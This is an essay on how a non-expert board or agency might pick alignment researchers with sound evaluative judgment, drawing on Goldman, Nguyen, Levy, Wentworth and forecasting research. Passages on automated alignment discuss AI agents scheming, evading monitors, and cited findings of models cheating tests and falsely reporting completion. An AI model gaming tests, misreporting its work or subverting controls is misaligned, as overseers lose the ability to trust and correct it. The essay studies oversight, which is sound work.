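# Identifying which alignment researchers have reliable evaluative judgment

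## Why it is hard to know whose judgment to trust in alignment

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, already do some of this research. They tune training methods against alignment metrics, write test environments for other models and read model outputs for signs of misbehaviour. According to *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026), a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence is to give agents a growing share of the work as they improve, until they have primary responsibility for it.

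Someone still has to accept or reject what the agents produce. A small oversight panel would probably do this, deciding which results a developer relies on when it builds and releases the next model. Someone also has to pick the panel. This selector might be a company's board, a government agency or a foundation, and will often know little about alignment. A selector who could check the research directly would have little need for a panel, so the selector ends up judging the candidates for the panel rather than the research.

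Alignment has very little record of who has been right before, which is the obvious evidence to check when assessing a researcher's judgment. No one has yet aligned a system far more capable than humans, so few researchers have a confirmed history of being right about what works on one.

### Judging research and producing it

Evaluative judgment is the ability to tell whether a piece of research is sound and whether it matters for its stated goal. It differs from the ability to produce research.

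Suppose a group of AI agents builds an honesty test. The test consists of several thousand questions that a model can answer correctly, with incentives to answer falsely. The agents then try a new training method, and the rate of false answers drops from 12% to 1%. They recommend the method for the next, stronger model. Designing the questions, writing the code and getting the statistics right all take skill.

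The reviewer who receives the report must instead decide whether a result of 1% on today's model is evidence about a stronger one. It may not be, even if the code is flawless. Today's model may have detected that it was being tested, or its training data may have resembled the test questions so closely that it learned to pass this test and little else. Even if neither happened, a stronger model may be better at spotting tests and may have more to gain from deceiving people.

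Bowkis and colleagues make a related point about training AI agents to do research, using honesty tests as an example. One might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But the agent would only learn how models behave in those tests. If the tests measure honesty badly, it can become excellent at predicting their results without learning anything useful about honesty.

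The researchers who run the best experiments may also make the best reviewers, but someone could be good at research without having good strategic judgment. Anyone choosing reviewers should want evidence about whether the two go together.

### What experiment and proof can settle

The fewer other ways there are to check a piece of research, the more its evaluation depends on the reviewer's judgment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research on this basis in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). The easiest kind to evaluate is what he calls "number-go-up" research, where the evaluator mainly checks whether a clear quantitative metric improved. Much of the work on making AI more capable is like this. "Normal science" is harder, and evaluators ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, or whether the mathematics is correct. Carlsmith includes mathematics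 here because the methods for checking it are strong and well established. The hardest kind is conceptual research, which can't rely mainly on experiments or formal methods, so people have to rely on "just thinking about it". His examples from outside alignment are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate, where he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress.

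People can check some alignment research by experiment, such as a study of whether a certain kind of training reduces deception on a benchmark, and some by proof, such as a theorem about a learning algorithm. They can check conceptual alignment research only by argument. One example is the claim that a model with bad goals would have reason to behave well in every test its developers could run, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good goals.

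Judgment matters most for conceptual arguments because so little else can correct a reviewer's mistake. If a reviewer wrongly approves an experiment, another laboratory can rerun it and get a different result, and proof-checking software can find the gap in a wrongly approved proof. Only a better argument can show that a reviewer was wrong to approve a conceptual one, and the reviewer and the critic may never agree on which argument is better.

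Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic. He thinks much alignment research is empirical enough to count as normal science, which people evaluate reasonably well, and he would automate that part first. Large amounts of automated empirical work could then improve the tools for evaluating everything else, such as methods that use AI to help people check AI. He also notes that difficulty with evaluation would slow automation in many other valuable fields, so many people will work on the problem. But he worries that their help could arrive too late, and that mistakes in other fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment. He also worries that alignment is a young field with few experts who can give feedback, which bears directly on choosing whose judgment to trust.

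The plan depends on separating the empirical part from the conceptual part, and the honesty test suggests that this is awkward. The experiment is ordinary science, but the step from its result to a claim about a stronger model is an argument that nobody can yet test. A paper can consist almost entirely of experiments and still depend on one such step for all of its importance.

### Why reviewers may miss what AI agents get wrong

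An automated alignment programme has to deliver what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation of agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The assessment might be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgment. It has to show low risk and be calibrated, so that if assessors call many systems 99% likely to be safe, about 99 in 100 of them are. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its own successor. An error at one stage can therefore corrupt the evidence at the next.

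Some of the tasks involved in such an assessment are crisp, meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it. Others are fuzzy, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether the output is any good. Fuzziness alone causes few problems. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, though few could write down the rule they use. Evaluation is harder for what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, those "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". A larger panel of reviewers can outvote most random, independent mistakes, but not systematic ones that all its members are inclined to make.

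Any overall safety assessment involves deciding what its measurements imply about alignment. Developers cannot put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers study proxies, such as honesty tests or probes of a model's internal workings, and judge how relevant each proxy is.

The other task is combining evidence whose errors are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some reason to think the next agent is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming as if it is, and that the reviewer starts from even odds. If the papers are independent, together they raise the odds against scheming to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of scheming. If their results are perfectly correlated, they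 provide no more evidence than one paper, and the chance of scheming is one in three. A reviewer who mistook the second case for the first would underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of several hundred, even if every paper were correct.

Human researchers make these errors too, but the paper also claims that errors in AI-generated research will be harder to catch. Its most persuasive reason is optimisation pressure. Developers train agents on human approval, which removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers do not think to look for them. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so their errors are more alike than those of separate human teams. Agents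 also write a lot, and reviewers in a hurry check less carefully. Eventually, a solution may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

The paper argues for these claims but reports no experiment comparing how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written and human-written alignment research. It does cite findings that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples. These findings show that models sometimes produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them. They are weaker evidence about whether reviewers would be fooled, since somebody had to catch the cheating to count it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still relatively easy to spot, but their prediction is about harder work and later models.

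They also list careful selection and training of judges among the ways to improve human judgment, but say these measures are probably insufficient because human judgment is fundamentally limited. They prefer more sophisticated protocols that break a hard question into easier ones, though they acknowledge that not all the pieces will be easy. Someone will still have to decide, for example, how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether a different model is scheming, and experts will disagree. So a better protocol changes what the panel has to judge, but the selector still has to find people who judge it well.

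### What a verified record would consist of

A track record is a person's past judgments together with whatever later showed them right or wrong. It is of little use to someone deciding whom to trust unless the person stated each judgment before the answer was available, and specifically enough that it could turn out wrong. "This method will still work on a model trained with ten times the computing power" is specific enough, but "this method looks promising" is not. The record must also include the person's wrong judgments, and something other than colleagues' opinions must determine which judgments were right.

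A track record has to be long to distinguish good judgment from luck. Someone who flips a coin on ten yes-or-no questions will get seven or more right about 17% of the time, so in a field of twenty coin-flippers, three or four would look like decent judges. On a hundred questions, the chance of getting seventy or more right by coin flip falls to about 1 in 25,000. Few researchers in any field have recorded a hundred clear, dated judgments about which results would hold up.

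Most sciences manage without such records because events correct their mistakes anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show how badly experts can judge and how a field recovers. They think recovery is harder where hypotheses are hard to verify, as in psychology. They think alignment is in a worse position still, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

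Almost no one has a verified record of judging the outcome that matters most, which is whether an alignment method keeps working on a system well beyond human ability, because researchers can reliably test their methods only on weaker systems, where misalignment is often easy to see. All the records available today are about more immediate questions, such as how an experiment will turn out or whether a paper has a flaw. Anyone using these records to decide whose judgment to trust has to guess how well they predict good judgment about far more capable systems.

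### Who has the job now

No developer has publicly handed its alignment research to a panel of the kind described above. The closest existing role is that of outside assessors who work inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one that gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, a single staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

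Anthropic made the arrangement ongoing in October 2026. Six METR employees now have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's six-person team is spending four months looking for signs that models subvert the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks on site to study how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026). The reviewer of the honesty test faces a very similar question.

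Anthropic and OpenAI each select the evaluators who assess them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires expertise in assessing frontier models, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company. It also reports that METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the pilot as a continuation of earlier joint work with OpenAI. The disclosed grounds for selection are therefore relevant expertise, freedom from certain conflicts and, at least for METR and Apollo, a previous working relationship. Expertise is the closest of these to evaluative judgment, but a company that requires it still needs a way to tell who has it.

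Critics have mostly focused on evaluators' independence and access. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, do not cover recent employment at a developer or pending job offers from one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four evaluators OpenAI chose but argues that they have less access than its chief executive had promised. Resolving both complaints could still leave open whose judgment to trust, because evaluators would still have to interpret the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors describe much of the confidential evidence they saw as having "multiple plausible interpretations". In a companion review of an Anthropic risk report, METR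 (2026) had extensive private data and agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A selector who wants better grounds than these has four main options. The first is to look for evidence that a non-expert can interpret, such as credentials, conflicts of interest and how a candidate handles criticism. The second is to have candidates put probabilities on future events, then score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The third is to ask other researchers whose judgment they trust, giving more weight to the ratings of people who are themselves highly rated. The fourth is to give candidates research that contains planted errors and count how many they find.

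## Can a non-expert tell which expert to trust?

A selector can begin with evidence that requires no knowledge of alignment to interpret. Philosophers have long argued about how far such evidence goes. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether one man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gave the question its modern form, in which a novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has to decide which to believe. Scientists can assess one another's claims by comparing them with what they already know. The novice can't use this method because they have no opinions on the subject, or none worth relying on.

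Goldman thinks the philosopher John Hardwig was too pessimistic in describing a layperson's trust in experts as blind. A novice lacks the expert's reasons for a claim, but may have other reasons to think one expert's grounds are better than another's. Similarly, a juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

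Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts' expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Experts' arguments give a novice limited help in deciding whom to trust. Most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. The novice can't judge how well they support the conclusion either, but can observe how the debate goes. If one expert answers every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never has an answer in return, the first probably knows more. Goldman admits that this is a delicate inference, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also have quick answers. Grundmann, in the chapter *Experts*, gives debate performance almost no weight,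 because a quack may perform as well as a real expert or better. Judging the objections by their quality instead of their number would take expertise that the novice lacks.

Experts' interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Someone who knows only who paid for each study has some reason to trust one more than another. This helps when the two experts have different interests. If a whole field has the same bias, perhaps because all its members attract more funding when outsiders think their evidence is strong, comparing its members won't reveal it. Grundmann adds that a lack of bias is no sign of expertise, because many honest and impartial people know nothing about the subject.

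Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice can check some of an expert's past answers without becoming an expert, because a claim that only experts can assess at one time may be checkable by anyone later. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city will be able to tell on the day. If an astronomer makes a series of such predictions and they come true, a novice who knows no astronomy can conclude that she has some special knowledge. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers. Almost none of the ways to attempt a moon landing would have worked, so the people who found one that did were probably not guessing.

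A few verified records can also support trust in many other people. If an expert has proved reliable, the people she trained are more likely to be reliable too, and the novice can ask her about people she did not train.

Grundmann points out that the method has narrow limits. Astrophysicists and chemists make predictions of this kind, but mathematicians, historians and philosophers generally don't. Many other scientific predictions come true only in a laboratory, where a layperson could not interpret the result.

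### When agreement adds evidence

The remaining sources depend on other experts. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since established experts certify trainees who have mastered the methods and facts those experts accept. His example of worthless agreement is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so additional followers give the novice no further reason to think the guru is right.

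Goldman makes the argument precise with Bayes' rule. Let H be the disputed claim, X the leader and Y a second person who agrees with X. The novice should revise their belief by the likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence if H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. When X and Y both believe H, the ratio is

P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H) × P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)

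The first fraction measures how much evidence X's opinion provides alone, and the second measures how much Y's opinion adds. A blind follower agrees with X whether or not H is true, so the second fraction is 1/1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y goes along with X only 40% of the time, regardless of whether X is right, because 0.4/0.4 is also 1.

Suppose X believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the novice starts at even odds.

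| Second expert | Agrees when X is right | Agrees when X is wrong | Combined ratio | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4 | 80% |
| Blind follower | 100% | 100% | 4 | 80% |
| Hears X's reasons and checks them | 90% | 60% | 6 | 86% |
| Independent and as good as X | 80% | 20% | 16 | 94% |

A large majority can therefore be weaker evidence than a small minority. Suppose X and fifty blind followers accept H, and two independent experts as good as X reject it. The majority's view is evidence for H at 4 to 1, and the minority's is evidence against it at 16 to 1. Together they come to 4 to 1 against H, so the novice should think H about 80% likely to be false.

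Goldman accepts that an expert who is not fully independent of X can still add evidence. An expert who listens to X, thinks of objections that X missed and finds answers to them adds evidence, because that expert might have caught X's mistake. Goldman gives no weight to people who would agree with X whether or not X was right. *When experts disagree* (Coady, 2006) rejects even this restriction. Coady agrees that it is often a bad idea to go by the number of experts on each side, but argues that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that the formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. He ends with a qualified defence of going by the numbers.

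A later case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey shows how someone who merely copies can add evidence. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* retells it as a logic exam. Chad copies Beth's answer without checking it, but only after satisfying himself that she is good at logic. Suppose an onlooker thinks Beth is equally likely to be good, getting 90% of true-or-false questions right, or to be guessing. Her answer alone makes the onlooker 70% confident in it. If Chad would copy her 80% of the time when she is good and 30% of the time when she is guessing, learning that he copied her raises the onlooker's confidence to 79%, although Chad never looked at the question.

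Goldman's formula can accommodate this, because Chad is more likely to copy Beth when she is right. So a selector shouldn't dismiss a researcher's supporters just because they defer to the researcher. The selector also needs to know how carefully they chose whom to defer to.

Two reviewers who share a source may also each give a novice some reason to believe a claim. Alves and Posselt's survey of this debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describes two experts who separately read the same new book and are convinced by it. Each uses their own expertise to judge the book, so a novice has more reason to believe its claim after hearing from both. The same would apply to two panel members who read the same AI-written report.

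Barnett still thinks dependence matters, and his best example involves no copying. In it, Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people go by the birds' strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn judges a chicken to be female and the millions judge it to be male, the chance that it is male is only about 50%, because each side is using just one method. Once the novice knows what one of the millions thinks, he can predict what all the others think. Alignment researchers who all assessed AI systems using the same theory of how models behave would resemble those millions, however honest and competent they were.

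### Where only experts can recognise experts

Goldman's hopes depend on claims that anyone can eventually check. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen considers fields where non-experts can never check the claims. He calls a domain a cognitive island if people need expertise in it to recognise other experts. Such a domain has no test of expertise whose result a non-expert can interpret, and no link to another domain that has such a test.

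Axe-throwing fails the first condition, because anyone can test a supposed expert by asking them to hit a target. Aeronautical engineering fails it less directly. Most people can't follow an engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash, which is a reason to trust the profession and its licences. Particle physics meets the first condition, because outsiders can't judge the physics, but it fails the second, because nuclear engineers rely on it and outsiders can see that their reactors work. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands. Isolation comes in degrees, and he calls a near-island a cognitive swamp. His example is high-end finance, which outsiders found very hard to check before the mortgage crash.

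The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that nobody can make use of moral experts, because only people who don't need a moral expert can recognise one. Nguyen replies that most people fall somewhere between complete novice and complete expert. If someone agrees with a friend on every question they have both thought through, but takes a month to reach conclusions the friend reaches at once, it makes sense to defer to the friend in an emergency. Someone who knows they have a blind spot can rely on a person whose judgment has been good everywhere they can check it. Partial experts can even recognise people better than themselves, since an adviser who keeps producing arguments they had not thought of, but accept on reflection, probably understands the subject better than they do.

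Unlike complete novices, people with some expertise can use it to choose advisers, but it does not protect them if their own judgment is badly wrong to begin with. They will choose advisers who seem sensible by the same faulty standards, become more confident when those advisers agree with them, and then use their worsened judgment to choose the next ones. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. It can happen even when everyone is honest and conscientiously checks their views with others. Listening to everyone equally does not reliably solve the problem. Nguyen cites computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which it worked only if the most confident people were also the most likely to be right.

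An oversight panel could form in the same way. Suppose a company's board slightly overrates the evidence from honesty tests. Candidates who share this view will seem the most sensible to the board, and once appointed they will approve research that relies on such tests. The board will see those approvals as confirmation of its view when it chooses the next members.

Nguyen also concludes that people on an island can't establish a certificate of expertise that everyone accepts, because those with different views will rank the candidates differently. A private individual might manage without one, but a government agency that appoints a panel has to justify its choice to people who disagree with it.

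### How isolated is alignment research?

Non-experts can test experts in experimental alignment research by checking their predictions. If a researcher predicts that a new training method will bring false answers on a benchmark below 3%, a selector who knows nothing about training can see whether it did. Nguyen suggests that outsiders can't tell good work from garbage in number theory, but proof-checking software now lets them do so, at least for proofs written in a form the software accepts. Mathematics also has many links to engineering, which give outsiders another way to judge it.

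These tests leave out much of what the selector needs to know, because they don't settle conceptual questions. Someone can predict a benchmark score without knowing whether the benchmark measures honesty. Software can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that a real AI system satisfies them.

Conceptual alignment research meets Nguyen's first condition. A layperson can't check an argument about systems far more capable than humans, and at present nobody else can either.

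The second condition is less clear. Engineers may rely on conceptual arguments when they decide how to test or restrict a model, much as nuclear engineers rely on particle physics. But a reactor designed with the wrong physics would probably not work, while a model released because of a mistaken safety argument might work well until it had the ability and opportunity to do serious harm. A successful release is therefore only weak evidence that the argument was right. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes the related point that measures such as revenue eventually show whether AI capabilities research succeeded, but people can evaluate alignment only with their own fallible judgment.

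The link to experiments is stronger. A conceptual argument may imply something about how today's models will behave under particular conditions, and researchers can test whether they do behave that way. Someone whose arguments repeatedly led to surprising predictions that came true would deserve some trust on questions nobody can check. So conceptual alignment research is probably a swamp rather than an island, in Nguyen's terms, and the arguments about much more capable systems are its most isolated part.

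### Whether novices can apply the criteria

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that Goldman's five sources solve the problem even in well-connected fields such as climate science. He accepts that they are the right things to consider and thinks people already consider them. But he argues that applying them well enough to settle a real dispute takes expertise that the novice lacks.

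Agreement among experts is useful evidence to a novice only if the novice knows the experts are independent enough. But scientists rightly rely on one another all the time. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and co-authors often can't replicate each other's share of the work. The right amount of deference varies between fields and even subfields. To judge whether climate sceptics are being fair when they dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink, a novice would need to know how much climate scientists should defer to each other.

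Track records are also hard for a non-expert to use. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. In larger disputes, experts may not even agree on what happened. Levy notes that they still dispute how the 2008 recession affected mortality, although deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure. Where a record is clear, he says, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. As with the brake pads, if an AI developer adds a safeguard and nothing goes wrong, an outsider can't tell whether the safeguard was necessary.

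Credentials and interests also don't help a non-expert much when both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, once president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of the industry-backed campaigners whom Levy calls merchants of doubt. Mainstream scientists also have incentives, including grants and prestige. Levy does not think these incentives distort climate science the way industry money does, but he thinks it takes expertise to see the difference.

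Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge questions outside their field, where they are often unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who adjudicates between two experts does much the same with even less knowledge. In practice, he thinks, people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university, for example, will trust the people it appoints. If that trust is misplaced, they can check credentials just as diligently and end up further from the truth. This resembles Nguyen's echo chamber, but Levy does not need to assume that the field is a cognitive island, where only experts can recognize other experts.

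Levy recommends giving up on teaching novices to choose better and improving the signals around them instead. As societies grew larger and more anonymous, buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller's reputation. Trade associations, stock exchanges and government measures filled some of the gap. Levy wants similar arrangements for knowledge, so that real experts are easier to notice than charlatans and widely trusted institutions endorse well-validated claims. He warns that such arrangements could give too much power to whoever runs them.

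Levy's objection is strongest for members of the public who face a well-funded imitation of expertise. Goldman observes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses' records. But a board or agency with a budget and a few months can set questions for its candidates, wait for the answers and keep the results, which would be a small example of the better signals Levy recommends. It still has to choose the questions, though, and if it can't tell which ones matter, it may precisely measure an irrelevant skill.

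### Buying research one cannot judge

John Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, raises the same problem about outsourcing research to AI systems. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks that people who hand alignment research to AI will be like the client, not knowing what they need, what to ask for or which requests make sense. He finds even the sketch too optimistic, because the client has already hired a competent expert. A client this ignorant could just as easily have hired someone equally ignorant, or someone happy to hide the problems.

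In Wentworth's main example, a person asks GPT-3, an early language model, whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has proposed. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model is not trying to deceive them, so they can trust its answer. The colleague's finding is correct, but the answer has no particular connection to whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this, and clients who don't notice a failure can't fix it by trial and error.

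He thinks better user interfaces could prevent some of these mistakes, but their designers would need the same expertise. He mainly advises anyone hoping to outsource alignment to learn more about it first, concentrating on the problems that will remain when systems are much smarter than humans. He does not expect anyone to become a true expert soon, but a client who learns a little more will usually get somewhat better results.

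A later review of Wentworth's post objects that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer argues that if this were mostly false, someone who had really solved alignment would be no more convincing than someone with a wrong solution, which does not seem to be the case. The reviewer accepts that an AI adviser might be deceptive and that a reckless company might follow reckless advice. A cautious company could still benefit if it moved one step at a time, thought hard about each proposal and had strong protections against deception. Nobody yet knows how to build those protections.

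People constantly buy work they could not do themselves, which also seems to count against Wentworth. President Kennedy could find out whether astronauts had reached the moon without understanding rockets, because anyone can recognise a moon landing, which is why Goldman uses the example too. But when buyers can't judge the result, as patients often can't, they usually depend on other experts to notice bad work, and that helps only if they know which experts to listen to.

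A more awkward reply, which seems right, is that people who can't recognise good alignment research can't safely rely on human researchers either. Wentworth's argument therefore also applies to the selector, who is looking for judgment rather than research. This makes his advice about partial knowledge more important. According to Nguyen, partial experts can find and use people with more expertise than they have, while complete novices can't. A selector who spent several months studying alignment might become a partial expert, but they might also learn the subject from one group of researchers and then prefer candidates who agreed with that group.

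### Which evidence a selector can use

Interests are the easiest of Goldman's five sources of evidence to check in alignment. A selector can ask who holds shares in an AI developer, who used to work for one and who hopes to. The answers may rule out some candidates, but they won't show which of the others have good judgment or reveal a mistaken belief that serves the whole field's interests.

Arguments are easy to obtain, because researchers publish their disagreements. For conceptual work they are almost the only evidence, but a selector without expertise can't judge them directly and may be impressed by fluency. The warning signs Grundmann takes from earlier work by Elizabeth Anderson are more useful. They include misrepresenting other people's arguments and citing only favourable evidence. A selector can check for misrepresentation by asking a candidate's opponents whether the candidate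 has described their views fairly.

Credentials can show that someone is competent in machine learning or mathematics. They are much weaker evidence that the person can tell whether a safety result will hold for a more capable system, because certifying bodies have no verified outcomes to base such a credential on. Grundmann advises laypeople to trust the people a well-functioning science has selected, and then to follow the consensus among them. Alignment is a young field where experts disagree about how to interpret the central evidence, so laypeople often have no consensus to follow.

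A selector can also ask researchers what they think of one another. These opinions are worth more if the researchers formed them independently, or at least chose carefully whom to follow. In a field with few experts, many are likely to have learned from the same people and to use the same methods. To know whether peer ratings identify good judges despite this, we need evidence from fields where someone has checked.

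Track records are currently the scarcest source of evidence, but a selector can create them by asking candidates to predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them, or to look for errors that testers have planted. If a few people do well, they can help to assess others, as Goldman suggests. This works only if their skill carries over from questions with known answers to conceptual questions. If it does not, the selector will have put the wrong people in charge of choosing the rest, and may have no independent way to find out.

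## Choosing people by their scored predictions

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected, credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) notes that if supposed experts could differ so much on such important matters, it was unclear what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock then collected experts' predictions and scored them.

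Someone choosing among alignment researchers who disagree could use their scored predictions. Scoring means comparing a probability with the result of an experiment, so it doesn't require following anyone's argument, and a researcher's eloquence or fame doesn't improve the score.

Scores can help in choosing people because accuracy is not mostly luck. People who have forecast accurately tend to keep doing so, and past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than intelligence tests or education do.

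### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A calibrated forecaster's probabilities match how often things happen. Good forecasts also need discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. A person can be calibrated without discrimination. For example, if it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish the rainy days from the dry ones.

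The Brier score depends on both. For N yes-or-no questions it is

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to "yes" on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it was no. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Many forecasting studies also add the squared error on "no", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question and makes 2 the worst possible.

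Suppose Ana and Ben both forecast five results from a laboratory's planned experiments.

| Question | Answer | Ana | Squared error | Ben | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a new training method bring false answers below 3%? | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Will the method work equally well on a larger model? | No | 60% | 0.36 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Will a second laboratory get the same result? | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |
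| Will the model notice most of the tests? | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Will the method make the model worse at coding? | No | 60% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.01 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.24** | | **0.102** |

Ana is calibrated, since she said 60% every time and three of the five answers were yes. But her forecasts don't distinguish those three questions from the other two. Ben leaned the wrong way on the fourth question and still has less than half her score. Five questions are too few to show whether he is calibrated, because he used each probability only once.

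A perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected score equal to the average of p(1 − p). That is 0.24 for someone who always says 60%, 0.16 for someone who always says 80% or 20%, and about 0.05 for someone who always says 95% or 5%. So among calibrated people, those who can justify the most confident forecasts score best. A selector should care more about discrimination than calibration, because poor calibration is easier to correct. If a researcher's 90% predictions come true 75% of the time, the selector can read "90%" as 75%, but no similar correction would make Ana's forecasts informative.

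The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Counting how often people put more than 50% on the correct outcome is not strictly proper, because a forecaster would lose nothing by exaggerating.

### Whether accuracy lasts

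Much of the evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began funding in 2011. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of these volunteers made about 199 events over two years, and found that forecasting skill was "surprisingly consistent over time".

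Each year the project picked out roughly the top 2% as superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate two years running, whereas people picked out by luck should have slipped back towards the average the next year. That result overstates how much of the accuracy came from the individuals themselves, though, because the project also put them in elite teams. *Rationality, superforecasting, and other psychometrics* (Leech, Yagudin and Grilo, 2023) lists stimulating teams among the reasons for the superforecasters' success, along with motivation, intelligence and open-mindedness.

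Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, compared past accuracy directly with psychological traits. They used two seasons of a later IARPA tournament, whose organisers assigned participants to research teams at random. Before forecasting, participants took tests of reasoning, numeracy, thinking style and political knowledge. They then gave probabilities for questions such as who would win Mexico's presidential election or what gold's closing price would be on a given day, and could revise their answers until the question closed.

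| | Season 1 (2018) | Season 2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 volunteers | 547 paid online workers |
| Questions | 188 | 398 |
| Average number each person answered | 14 | 55 |
| Correlation between accuracy in the first and second halves | 0.36–0.40 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Differences in accuracy explained by traits and demographics | 14% | 11% |
| The same, with past performance added | 57%, after 80 questions | 53%, after 200 questions |
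| Correlation of traits with accuracy on later questions | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Correlation of past performance with accuracy on later questions | 0.41 | 0.55 |

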